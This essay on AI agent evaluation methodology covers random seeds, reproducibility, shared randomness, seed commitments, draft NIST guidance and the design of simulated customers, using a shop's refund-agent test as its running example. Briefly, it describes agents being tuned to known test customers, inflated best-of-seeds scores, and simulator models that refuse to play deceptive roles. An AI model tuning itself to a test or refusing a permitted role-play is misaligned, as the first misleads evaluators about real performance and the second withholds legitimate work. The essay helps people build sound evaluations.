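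A test can replay perfectly and still give a different result with new seeds or when another team writes its own version. Suppose the evaluator uses seed 7 for all fifty runs, on a server in deterministic mode. The seed fixes the simulated customer's patience and every word that she and the agent write, so the fifty runs are the same conversation repeated. The agent refuses in all of them, the Wilson interval runs from 0.93 to 1, and anyone who restarts the software gets identical transcripts. But seed 7 happens to produce a customer who gives up after one refusal. With fifty different seeds, some customers keep pushing, and the agent might refuse only 38 of them. If another team writes a more cunning customer, the agent might refuse in only 30 of the fifty runs.

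Results can be reproducible even when individual runs are not. Two evaluators of a closed model may never see the same conversation twice and still get 45 and 46 refusals out of 50. That agreement is better evidence for a claim about the success probability than any replay. Replays are mainly useful to engineers who need to examine a particular run, for example to find out why the agent made a payment in run 17.

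### One extra draw

A pseudorandom generator applies a fixed rule to its last number to get the next one. A toy version might multiply by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after division by 16. Seed 7 gives 38, which leaves 6. Then 6 gives 33, which leaves 1, and the sequence continues:

6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, …

Generators in real software have vastly longer cycles, but whoever knows the rule and the seed still knows every number in advance.

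Suppose the refund test draws two random numbers for each customer. If the first is below 8, the customer gives up after one refusal; otherwise, she keeps pushing. If the second is below 4, the order lookup times out; otherwise, it works. After a time-out, one agent carries on without the order date. Another agent retries the lookup, which uses up one more number.

| | Agent that carries on | Agent that tries again |
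|---|---|---|
| Customer 1 | 6: gives up; 1: time-out | 6: gives up; 1: time-out; 8: works |
| Customer 2 | 8: pushes; 11: works | 11: pushes; 10: works |
| Customer 3 | 10: pushes; 5: works | 5: gives up; 12: works |
| Customer 4 | 12: pushes; 15: works | 15: pushes; 14: works |

The second lookup happens during the first conversation, but it changes the third customer from stubborn to easy. The two agents have taken different tests, although both reports would correctly give the seed as 7.

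To prevent this, each component needs its own stream of numbers. If patience and lookups use separate generators, an extra lookup can disturb only later lookups. Starting new streams for every run is better still, because then one conversation can't affect the next. Software can derive all these seeds from one master seed by attaching a label, such as "lookup, run 3", and scrambling the result. Without scrambling, different seeds can produce overlapping streams. In the toy generator, for example, seed 6 produces 1, 8, 11, 10 and so on, which is the seed-7 sequence one step later.

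### Same seed, different customer

Separate random streams keep the customer's name, product and patience the same for every agent, but not her words if a language model writes them. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) treats each token as a function of the probabilities the model just computed and random noise. A seed fixes only the noise, while the probabilities depend on the whole conversation so far, including everything the agent has written.

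For example, the software might draw a number between 0 and 1 and have the customer threaten a bad review if the number is below the probability of a threat. If the draw is 0.6, she threatens after a curt refusal, when the probability is 0.8, but not after a friendly one, when it is 0.3. From then on the two conversations have different histories, so the software compares every later draw with different probabilities.

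A language model plays the customer so that she can react to the agent, so this variation in her messages is not a defect. An evaluator could script the customer's messages to keep them identical, but she may then thank the agent for a refund it has just refused. It usually makes more sense to fix her features and instructions, let her words vary, and describe that variation in the test specification.

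### What an evaluator can fix in someone else's model

Evaluators who run an open model on their own server can also seed the agent's token draws. Companies that sell access to closed models offer less control. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Class*, a reference page for Ruby programmers, included temperature but no seed among the settings for requesting a response from the company's models. Some OpenAI models accept only the default temperature. When a model has no seed setting, the shop's evaluator can still seed the customer's features, the simulated tools and the order of the scenarios, but not the agent's token draws.

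The evaluator chooses the model by name in each request to OpenAI's interface. Some names include a date, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, and others don't, such as gpt-6-astra. A dated name normally stands for one fixed version, but a company may switch an undated name to a newer version. Dated versions don't last, though. OpenAI will shut down gpt-5.4-nano-2026-03-17 on 1 April 2027, just over a year after the date in its name. After that, nobody can replay or repeat a test of it, and only the records of earlier runs will remain.

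The model's name may not be enough to reproduce a test, even while the model is available. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that different providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one stores the model's numbers less precisely.

Different machines can also produce different scores. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested small mathematics models in the same configuration on five computer clusters. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, one model's average score differed by up to eight points between clusters, and another's by up to six. Once rounding differences have changed a few tokens, each cluster is in effect making fresh draws, so these gaps don't show that a model is better at mathematics on one cluster than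 on another. If single runs have a standard deviation of six points, ten-run averages from five clusters would typically spread over about four points by chance alone. A spread of eight points is more than chance usually produces, but not by a wide margin.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also compared two evaluation programs, keeping the model, machine, settings and seeds the same. One model scored 26.6% with both programs. Another scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. They describe such differences as generally one or two points, but these were zero and 4.5. With only three seeds per model, some of the 4.5-point gap may be chance, but programs also differ in how they word the prompt and extract the answer. An independent team using its own software would face the same difficulty in comparing scores.

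### Giving two systems the same luck

Even if a seed can't guarantee a replay, it can make a comparison cheaper. Suppose the shop's old agent, A, refuses the refund 80% of the time and its new agent, B, 90% of the time. The evaluator runs them in pairs, counts a refusal as 1 and a payment as 0, and subtracts A's result from B's. The variance of that difference is

Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

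The covariance, Cov(A, B), is the probability that both agents succeed minus the product of their success probabilities. If their runs are independent, the covariance is zero and the variance of the difference is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25.

Now suppose a single random number between 0 and 1 decides both results. A refuses if it is below 0.8, and B refuses if it is below 0.9. B then refuses whenever A does, so both refuse 80% of the time. The average difference is still ten points, but the covariance is 0.80 − 0.72 = 0.08, and the variance of the difference falls by twice that, to 0.09. To measure the difference with a standard deviation of three points, the shop needs about 278 pairs of independent runs but only 100 pairs with shared randomness.

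Corvelo Benz and colleagues apply this idea to the random draws that models use to generate text. For every token a model could write next, their software adds a random number to the logarithm of the token's probability, then picks the token with the highest total. Both models get the same random numbers, so if they compute the same probabilities, they pick the same token and chance can't give either an advantage.

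One experiment compared two small Llama models on multiple-choice questions in college computer science, with ten seeds per question. Using the same random bonuses for both models gave an equally accurate estimate of the difference in their scores with 40% fewer samples. The reduction reached 75% for more similar models but almost disappeared for very different ones, because their scores were uncorrelated.

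The method suits a developer comparing two versions of one model. Both models must use the same set of tokens, and the evaluator needs access to their token probabilities, which outsiders usually don't have for closed models. The method is likely to save less on long agent runs, because once two conversations diverge, the shared bonuses soon apply to unrelated choices.

An outside evaluator can still test both agents on the same customers. Suppose half of the customers are easy, so that either agent refuses 98% of the time, and the other half are stubborn, so that either agent refuses only 72% of the time. Using the same customers, rather than drawing new ones for each agent, reduces the variance of the difference between their measured refusal rates by 13%. This reduction is modest, but it requires no extra runs. The evaluator still needs many different seeds, each of which produces one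 customer for both agents.

Shared randomness needs more care when a judge picks the better of two answers. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o compare six Llama models' answers to 500 questions. With separate randomness, an 8-billion-parameter model tied for first place with a compressed copy of itself, but with shared randomness the original ranked first alone. They conclude that some leads in existing rankings may be due to chance in how the answers were generated.

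Part of the effect seems to come from ties, which add nothing to either model's win rate and are more common when similar models share their randomness. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two questions in which the ranking by win rate depends on whether the models share randomness. Ranking by wins minus losses gives the same order in both cases in that example, and the order matches the models' average accuracy. An evaluator who shares randomness in such comparisons should therefore probably count losses as well as wins.

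### Picking the best seed

A published seed lets others replay a result, but it doesn't show how many seeds the evaluator tried first. If a system's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five runs will exceed the true mean by 1.16 standard deviations on average, or about 1.7 points. Developers often announce improvements of only two or three points, and 1.7 points is most of that.

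| Runs tried | Average excess of the best run, standard deviation 1.5 | Average excess of the best run, standard deviation 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points | 7.4 points |
| 20 | 2.8 points | 9.0 points |

The larger standard deviation comes from Hochlehnert and colleagues, who ran DeepSeek's R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on AIME'24 with ten seeds and found a mean of 28.7% and a standard deviation of 4.8 points. A developer who ran the same unchanged model with five seeds and reported the best score could expect to report about 34%. Anyone who reran that seed on the same set-up would get the same figure.

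This can happen without anyone cheating. If the first run goes badly, a team will look for a bug, change something trivial and run the test again, but it will start writing the paper if the run goes well.

Hochlehnert and colleagues put the standard deviation across seeds at 5 to 15 points. The upper figure looks like a gap between seeds' scores rather than a standard deviation. With 30 independent answers, the standard deviation can't exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, and none in their results table is above 9.0. Even a standard deviation of 5 points is a serious problem, because one more correct answer out of 30 adds 3.3 points.

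Several groups reported clear gains after training R1-Distill-1.5B further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the resulting models under uniform conditions, with ten seeds on AIME'24 and AIME'25.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, the starting point | 28.7% ± 4.8 | 22.3% ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% ± 6.0 | 21.3% ± 4.2 |
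| Open-RS2 | 31.3% ± 7.7 | 22.7% ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% ± 4.6 | 24.7% ± 6.5 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% ± 5.5 | 24.0% ± 6.4 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% ± 6.6 | 30.3% ± 4.3 |

The figure after each ± is the standard deviation between seeds, and the uncertainty of a ten-run average is about a third of that. The reported gains for the three Open-RS models were 10–15%, but none of these models was significantly better than the starting point in the new test. DeepScaleR's gains held up, at about eight points in both years, which is more than three times the uncertainty of the difference.

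STILL-3 is harder to judge. Hochlehnert and colleagues count it among the models with no significant improvement, and it gained less than two points on AIME'25. But it gained six points on AIME'24, about 2.6 times the uncertainty, which would look convincing if that were the only test. Since they tested many models on six benchmarks, a few such results could arise by chance, so their caution seems reasonable.

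Lucky seeds probably don't explain the Open-RS results. According to the same paper, the Open-RS developers used 32 answers per question, which should have reduced the effect of chance to about one point. Differences in machines, settings, or the score used for the starting model are more likely causes. More seeds would not have corrected any of these, so Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend a standard package of software and rented machines that anyone can use. They also recommend at least ten seeds for small benchmarks. Some of the other developers they surveyed had relied on a single answer per question.

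### Published, secret and committed seeds

The shop's evaluator also has to decide who may know the seed, and when. If they publish it before the test, the developer can generate the same fifty customers and tune the agent to them.

A secret seed prevents developers from tuning a model to the test. NIST applies a similar principle to whole test datasets. Its new programme keeps the data away from models until the test, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. But if the seed stays secret, outsiders have to trust that the evaluator didn't try several seeds and keep the one with the most convenient result.

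A *commitment* avoids most of both problems. It relies on a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, but there should be no practical way to recover the text from the string or to find a second text that gives the same one. The evaluator can use it as follows:

1. Pick a long random seed and compute its hash.
2. Publish the hash together with the scenario, the check, the pass threshold and the number of runs.
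3. Obtain a fixed version of the agent from the developer and run the test.
4. Publish the seed, so that anyone can compute its hash, compare it with the published one, and generate the same customers.

The seed has to be long because a developer could find a short one by hashing every number below a million and checking which hash matches.

| Seed | Can the developer tune the agent to the customers? | Can the evaluator switch seeds after seeing results? | Can outsiders generate the customers? |
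|---|---|---|---|
| Published before the test | yes | no | yes |
| Secret | no | yes | no |
| Hash before the test, seed afterwards | no | no | yes, afterwards |

An evaluator who already has access to the agent could still try many seeds and commit to the best one. They can rule this out by announcing that the final seed will combine the committed one with a number nobody controls, such as the result of a later lottery draw. The evaluator could also publish ten hashes and reveal only the seed that gave the result they wanted. Each hash should belong to a named test, and readers should ask about any announced test that has no reported result.

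Once the seed is public, the developer can tune the agent to the customers that seed generates, so the next test needs a new seed. If the agent runs on a closed model, outsiders can regenerate the customers but not the agent's replies. They can verify that the evaluator didn't pick the customers to suit the result, but they need the records or fresh runs to check the result.

A commitment is a small part of *preregistration*, which means settling a study's aims and methods before collecting data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers preregistration best practice for AI evaluations. In its version, evaluators review and approve the planned experiments and a draft of the report before they start setting up the model for testing.

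### What NIST AI 800-2 asks evaluators to record

NIST AI 800-2, released for comment in January 2026, is draft voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests, from choosing a benchmark to reporting results. It appears to still be a draft. The comment period ended on 31 March, but the International Network's guide still linked to the initial draft in July. In early December, NIST's list of updates included a newer draft on another subject but no final version of AI 800-2.

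In its draft, NIST asks evaluators to document test settings, including the number of runs per task, and to track results over time. It suggests that they consider publishing results for individual tasks as well as totals, and it treats releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. In their comment on the draft, Princeton University researchers want NIST to go further and make repeated runs a basic requirement instead of a setting that evaluators can trade against cost. They also want reports to show how much each task's result varied between runs.

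The International Network's guide builds on the draft and is more specific about records. Evaluators should record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code, and all relevant settings, including the prompts and scoring rules. They should keep complete logs of the system under test and any judge model, and label each run as debugging, development or final. These labels would let a reader with all the logs count the attempts before the published one.

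That list has no separate entry for seeds. For a test with simulated customers, the evaluator should add the master seed, the date they chose it, and how they derived the other seeds from it.

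## Specifying test agents by a probability distribution

The evaluator's choice of possible customers, and of how often each kind appears, can by itself change whether an AI passes the test. The evaluator has to make this choice before a seed can determine which customer appears in a run.

Suppose the shop sorts people who ask for a late refund into three types. Accepting customers ask once and give up when the agent refuses. Persistent customers keep asking and threaten bad reviews. Deceptive customers make something up, such as a promise from an employee who has since left. The agent refuses the refund in 98% of runs with accepting customers, 85% with persistent ones and 40% with deceptive ones. Its overall success probability is the average of these rates, weighted by how common each type is. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it is

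0.6 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.883,

and with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, it is

0.3 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.709.

So the agent meets a threshold of 0.85 if 10% of customers are deceptive and misses it by 14 points if 40% are, although it treats each type of customer the same way in both cases. If accepting customers stay twice as common as persistent ones, the agent starts to fail when deceptive customers reach about 16%. A shop that found 10 deceptive customers in 100 past chats couldn't rule out a share that high, since the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 17%. More test runs wouldn't narrow this interval, because they don't measure how common deceptive customers are.

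### Six kinds of test agent

| Test agent | In the refund test | What the results can support |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Sends the same messages whatever the agent writes | How the agent handles these messages |
| Seeded replay | Brings back one particular customer | Whether a change to the agent fixed this case |
| Stated distribution | Has a type, patience and order drawn with published probabilities | The success rate for this mix of customers |
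| Language model in a role | Improvises from a line such as "you are an angry customer" | How the agent handles this model's idea of an angry customer |
| Held-out population | Comes from a group that the developer has never seen | Whether the agent copes with strangers from this group |
| Search for failures | Tries many lies and refines the ones that work | That a weakness exists, if the search finds one |

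These kinds overlap, since a customer drawn from a stated distribution usually still needs a language model to write her messages. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues, 2026) argues against leaving everything to the model. One-line roles, it argues, lead to nearly identical conversations, and if the model improvises freely, nobody can tell whether a different result came from the persona or from chance.

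Replays are harder when the customer was a real person. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, build simulated users from records of real sessions in which people worked with an agent on projects such as web apps and games. The record can't supply every reply, because a new agent will do something the old one didn't, so the simulator has to keep the person's goals and requirements while reacting to different work. If the person was irritable because the old agent was bad, the simulated user may be irritable with every agent and criticise a good one too.

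### How Atari games rewarded memory

Researchers who taught programs to play video games discovered the weakness of fixed scripts early. Many used the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of dozens of old Atari games. Each game started in the same state, and the same joystick movements always had the same outcome. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that a program could therefore get a high score by memorising a good sequence of moves and ignoring the screen.

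To show how well this worked, they describe a program called the Brute. It records every sequence of moves it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Their remedy was *sticky actions*. At every time step, the game ignores the player's choice with probability 0.25 and repeats the previous action instead. If the player sticks with a new action, it takes effect at once 75% of the time, one step late 19% of the time and two steps late 5% of the time. In general, the probability of a delay of k steps is 0.25ᵏ × 0.75. (The paper's formula has the two probabilities the wrong way round.)

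The table compares the Brute with DQN, a neural network that learns to play from the screen image.

| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute goes from twice DQN's score in Asterix and Space Invaders to a small fraction of it. Another learning program lost nearly a fifth of its score in those two games, so sticky actions may make the games slightly harder even for programs that do look at the screen.

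Machado and colleagues also considered other ways of adding randomness. A game can begin after a random number of idle steps, but it is still deterministic after that, and programs like the Brute still do well. Replacing some of the player's actions with random ones can penalize the player for moves it didn't choose. In Q\*bert, where the character hops around a pyramid, a single such move can send it over the edge.

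For the refund test, changing only the customer's name and product is like using a random start. The developer could still tune the agent to the rest of the script, for instance by having it refuse whenever the third message mentions a review. To prevent this, the test has to make some of its random choices during the conversation.

### Describing other drivers

Sticky actions specify all the added randomness with a single number. Tests of self-driving cars need many more numbers, because other road users vary in position, speed and reactions. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) presents a programming language for specifying probability distributions over such properties. A single line of code can place another car 20 to 40 metres ahead and up to 10 metres to either side, with every position in that area equally likely.

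Scenic can also describe behaviour. In one example, a driver brakes when a pedestrian comes too close. At the start of each run, Scenic draws the distance at which the driver reacts, between 4 and 7 metres. It draws a new braking strength at every time step, from a narrow bell curve. If it also redrew the distance at every step, a single high draw would be enough to make the driver brake, so the test would contain hardly any late brakers. The refund test should likewise draw each customer's patience once, rather than again for every message.

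Users of Scenic can add requirements, for example that two particular cars are never in view at the same time. If a simulation breaks a requirement, Scenic discards it and draws a new one. This changes the probabilities the user specified, and it can bias the result if meeting the requirement depends on what the system under test does. Suppose the shop keeps only conversations in which the customer threatens a bad review. In 100 runs, the agent pays immediately in 10, before the customer can make the threat, and refuses in 81 of the other 90. The agent's success rate is 81%, but the shop would report 90% because it discards the 10 runs in which the agent paid immediately.

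Fremont and colleagues also connect Scenic to VerifAI, a tool that searches for failures. VerifAI can start from the stated probabilities and gradually shift them towards situations in which the system has failed. This finds problems faster, but the failure rate during the search is much higher than the failure rate on the road. An evaluator can correct for this by weighting each run by its stated probability divided by its probability under the search. If a search makes 80% of customers deceptive instead of 10%, each run with a deceptive customer gets a weight of one eighth. The correction works only if the search records its probabilities and never assigns zero probability to a customer who could turn up.

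### Partners the system has never met

An evaluator can train the other agents instead of writing out how they behave. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) did this in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. Melting Pot is a set of simulated worlds for several AI players. In one world, players earn rewards by picking berries, but the berries stop growing if nobody takes the time to clean the river.

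Developers can train their agents in each world as much as they like, but in the test, some of the other players come from a *background population* that the agents have never met. This population is a probability distribution over policies, where a policy is a complete rule for choosing actions. The test draws each background player independently from this distribution.

Keeping the background players out of training matters because agents that train together get used to each other's habits. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) warn in *Melting Pot 2.0* that developers can mistake this for progress. Their version has more than 50 worlds and 250 test scenarios, and it lets the distribution of background players depend on a player's role, such as Bach fan or Stravinsky fan in a game about agreeing where to meet.

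The proportion of strangers is part of the specification too. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a company that doesn't know whether its self-driving cars will be a small minority on the road or, if they sell well, the majority. Melting Pot tests both situations. Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward often coped worse with strangers than agents trained to maximise their own.

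A good score is evidence of how an agent performs with unfamiliar players like those in the background population, which are trained programs, not people. The test also depends on developers not training against the held-out players. The shop could likewise hold back a set of customer profiles and, as with seeds, replace them once developers know them.

### A specification for the refund test

A full distributional specification lets someone else create the same population of customers without asking the evaluator anything. Here is one for the refund test.

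| Part of the specification | Refund test |
|---|---|
| People covered | English-speaking customers who ask by chat for a refund after the 14-day limit |
| Customer type | Accepting 0.6, persistent 0.3, deceptive 0.1, based on 1,000 past chats |
| Requests before giving up | Accepting: 1. Persistent: 3 to 6. Deceptive: 2 to 4. Each number in a range is equally likely |
| Age of the order | 15–20 days with probability 0.8 for deceptive customers and 0.4 for others; otherwise 21–60 days. Each day in a range is equally likely |
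| Opening message | Vague with probability 0.5 for accepting customers and 0.2 for others; otherwise clear |
| Order lookup | Times out with probability 0.02 |
| Timing of the draws | Customer's features once per run, time-outs at each lookup, wording at each message |
| Test agent | gpt-5.5-2026-04-23 at temperature 1, with its full prompt attached. It sees the customer's details and the chat, but not the shop's instructions |
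| Sampling | 200 runs per customer type, all other features drawn at random from the recorded master seed. The overall rate uses the weights above |
| End of a run | The customer gives up, the agent pays, or the customer has sent 12 messages |
| Void runs | A fault on the customer's server, or a customer who contradicts her assigned details. Repeat with the same features, at most twice, and report the number for each type |

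The past chats are the weakest part. The estimate from a thousand chats is that between about 8% and 12% are deceptive, which is precise enough to rule out 16%. But the shop can only count the lies it noticed, because it can't tell a successful lie from an honest complaint.

The probabilities for the order's age depend on the customer's type, because a customer who is three days late has a more believable story than one who is six weeks late. Separate lists of probabilities would omit this dependence.

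The shop runs 200 tests with each customer type, even though the types aren't equally common. If it divided the 600 runs according to the weights, only 60 would have a deceptive customer, the type the agent handles worst. With equal numbers, the shop learns more about the difficult cases and can still use the weights to calculate the overall rate. Anyone who expects more deceptive customers can recalculate that rate with their own weights.

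Some models may refuse to lie, even when playing a character, which would make the run void. If the shop dropped those runs without replacing them, it would lose mostly deceptive customers. Whoever decides whether a customer contradicted her details shouldn't know if the agent passed.

*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026), a test of companion chatbots, is a real example of documented sampling. It divides about 18,385 segments of real conversations into three groups, draws 999 in total, and states a sampling rate and weight for each group. It also lists what it excluded, including conversations with users in acute crisis, so a good result isn't evidence that a chatbot handles those users well.

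### The same agent with different customers

Even a careful specification leaves the customer's words to a language model, and the choice of model can change the score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran the 115 shop tasks from τ-bench with GPT-4o as the agent, changing only the model that played the customer.

| Model playing the customer | Tasks the agent completed |
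|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% ± 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% ± 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% ± 3.5 |

The figure after each ± is the standard deviation over three runs. The gap of nearly nine points between the two Claude models is about three times the standard deviation of the gap, so chance probably doesn't explain it. However, three runs give only a rough estimate of that deviation.

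Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. With the American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The tasks were chosen so that the agent averaged 50% with simulated customers, so the overall gap between simulated customers and American participants is only about five points. The 67% to 76% success rates in the table are not comparable, because these 18 tasks were harder.

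Results on individual tasks differed much more. On tasks where the agent had failed all five runs with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five runs, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time. Chance may account for part of the first result. An agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task will fail all five runs about 17% of the time, so tasks selected because the agent failed every run will tend to look harder than they are.

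The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English, but only 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. For speakers of that dialect aged 55 or over, the figure was 33.4%, though there were only 22 of them. Among participants under 35, the differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

Simulated customers used polite phrases in 39% of their messages and real customers in 20%. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks changed difficulty level. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that the prompt matters, because they set each level from five runs. A task with a 50% success rate would change level in three out of four repetitions even with the same prompt.

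A larger comparison also suggests that simulated customers are too easy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Most general-purpose models were easier customers, and the agent's success rate with them reached as high as 77.8%. These simulated customers tended to give all their details at once and rarely got angry when something went wrong.

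Better instructions don't necessarily solve this. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their own findings, some of the simulator's habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the conclusions hold.

The people in both studies were paid participants playing a part. Someone who really wants a refund may well push harder than they did, so even these figures could overstate how well a shop's agent would perform.

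### Building more varied customers

Khedar and colleagues at PayPal give each simulated customer 23 features with published distributions. Six are facts about the person, such as country (40% are in the US) and age (5% are 65 or older). Twelve are traits such as patience, each set by adding a little random noise to a profile's value between 0 and 1. Five are emotions that depend on the scenario. For example, a payment dispute raises frustration by 0.25 and lowers trust by 0.20.

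The model that plays the customer receives only "low", "medium" or "high" for each trait, and "high" starts at 0.70. With the published noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.08, a profile with a patience of 0.72 comes out as "medium" 40% of the time, so the profile alone would give a reader the wrong idea of these customers.

Agents achieved the customer's goal in 51.2% of conversations with the "budget-conscious" profile and 67.0% with the easiest one, so the mix of profiles can move an overall score by up to 15.8 points. Khedar and colleagues say the spread reproduces real differences in difficulty, but they haven't yet had people judge how realistic the customers are.

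Their results also show why correlations belong in a specification. They draw the phrasing of a request independently of the persona.

| Profile | Simple request | Vague request |
|---|---|---|
| Tech-savvy | 72.1% | 54.8% |
| Error-prone | 61.2% | 36.5% |

If half of a company's customers are tech-savvy, half are error-prone, and half of all requests are vague, the overall rate still depends on how profile and phrasing are related. It is 56.2% if they are unrelated, 54.3% if the error-prone customers make all the vague requests, and 58.0% if the tech-savvy customers make them all.

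Another approach is to fit the simulated customers to real conversations. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), a language model repeatedly rewrote a program that generates personas, and the search favoured versions whose conversations looked human and covered the range of human behaviour. For the shop and airline tasks, the search compared them with 495 conversations from the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues. Judges who didn't know which was which took the resulting customers for human 80.4% of the time, compared with 46.5% for the standard simulator and 80.0% for real people.

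For estimating a success rate, how closely the simulated customers' range of behavior matches that of humans is more useful to know than whether they fool the judges. A simulator that always played the same convincing impatient customer could fool the judges every time but would represent nobody else. The distributions of 19 measured habits, such as message length and how often customers push back, overlapped with the human ones by 79%, up from 56%. The method also copies whatever is unusual about its comparison data, which here came from people playing a role.

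A specification is only useful if the model follows it. In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) specified personas by writing habits, such as how often they hedge, ask questions or use capitals, each set at a level from "none" to "high". They then counted these features in the conversations and scored how well the order of the personas matched the specified order, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no relationship.

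| Model playing the customer | Persona described in general terms | Persona described by writing habits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.02 | 0.02 |

If Gemini plays the customers, a shop could publish a detailed customer distribution and still test its agent on simulated customers who all write much the same way. Even the models that followed the instructions could do so mechanically, for example by starting sentence after sentence with "um". Konnelly and colleagues removed conversations that failed for technical reasons and dropped test conditions with many failures. Such exclusions are another reason to report void runs by condition.

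Existing checks on simulators miss many faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten faults, such as a user who approves broken work, and tested four published sets of measures on them. The best set detected six faults and the worst detected none. None of the four detected that the simulated user had been instructed to favour one particular agent, which could decide the result of a comparison. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but they had designed them with these gaps in mind. For the refund test, simply counting how often the persistent customers actually ask before they give up would already help.

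### Whose customers should count

The obvious choice is the mix of customers the shop expects, which gives the right average cost if every wrongful refund costs the same. But the agent's behavior can change this mix. Once people find out that a made-up promise works 60% of the time, more of them will try it, and an agent that passed with 10% deceptive customers fails with 16%.

Judging the agent by its worst group protects people whose poor results an average would hide, such as the older speakers of African American Vernacular English in the study by Seshadri and colleagues. But somebody has to define the groups. If an agent succeeds with probability 0.9 for every customer, and the evaluator splits the customers into 20 groups with 50 runs each, the worst group will typically score just above 80%. An evaluator who picks the groups after seeing the results can make almost any agent look unfair.

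Fraudsters choose whichever lie works, so a test agent that searches for failures is closer to the real threat. Averaging over test agents or using a fixed group of them makes little sense for fraud. The result should be reported with the number of attempts, as with Google's hacking challenges.

The shop often doesn't have to choose, because it can give a verdict for each group. Suppose the agent refuses in 196 of 200 runs with accepting customers, 170 with persistent ones and 80 with deceptive ones. Against a threshold of 0.85, the verdict is pass for accepting customers, inconclusive for persistent ones and fail for deceptive ones. These verdicts are much more useful than an overall rate of 0.883 or 0.709, because the shop could let the agent handle ordinary requests and hand off any chat in which a customer mentions an earlier promise.

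Health tests already report results this way. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) ran 1,200 conversations with each of 12 health agents and reported conversation quality by patient personality. Agents built on Qwen3 did worst with anxious patients, while most of the others did worst with terse or confused ones. An evaluator who had assumed that anxious patients were the hardest would have missed most agents' main weakness.

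Separate verdicts need enough runs in every group, and the shop still has to decide whether a failure in one group should stop the release. That depends on whether it can recognise customers in that group in time to route them elsewhere. It can spot a customer who mentions a promise, but it can't route people by a dialect or an age that it doesn't know, so the agent has to be good enough for those groups before it goes live.

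## Error bars on a benchmark score

Most published results are a single average over many scenarios, which benchmark papers call questions or items. Suppose the shop writes 200 customer requests and its agent handles 67% of them correctly. The right error bar for that score depends on which requests the shop cares about. If it cares only about these 200, the only source of chance is the agent, which may do better or worse on the next run. If the 200 stand for the thousands of requests that real customers will send, the choice of requests also adds chance, because another 200 might have been easier or harder.

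*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) defines *benchmark accuracy* as performance on the fixed set of questions and *generalized accuracy* as performance on all potential questions like them. The average score can estimate both, but the two need different error bars. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, evaluators may choose either measure as long as they say which.

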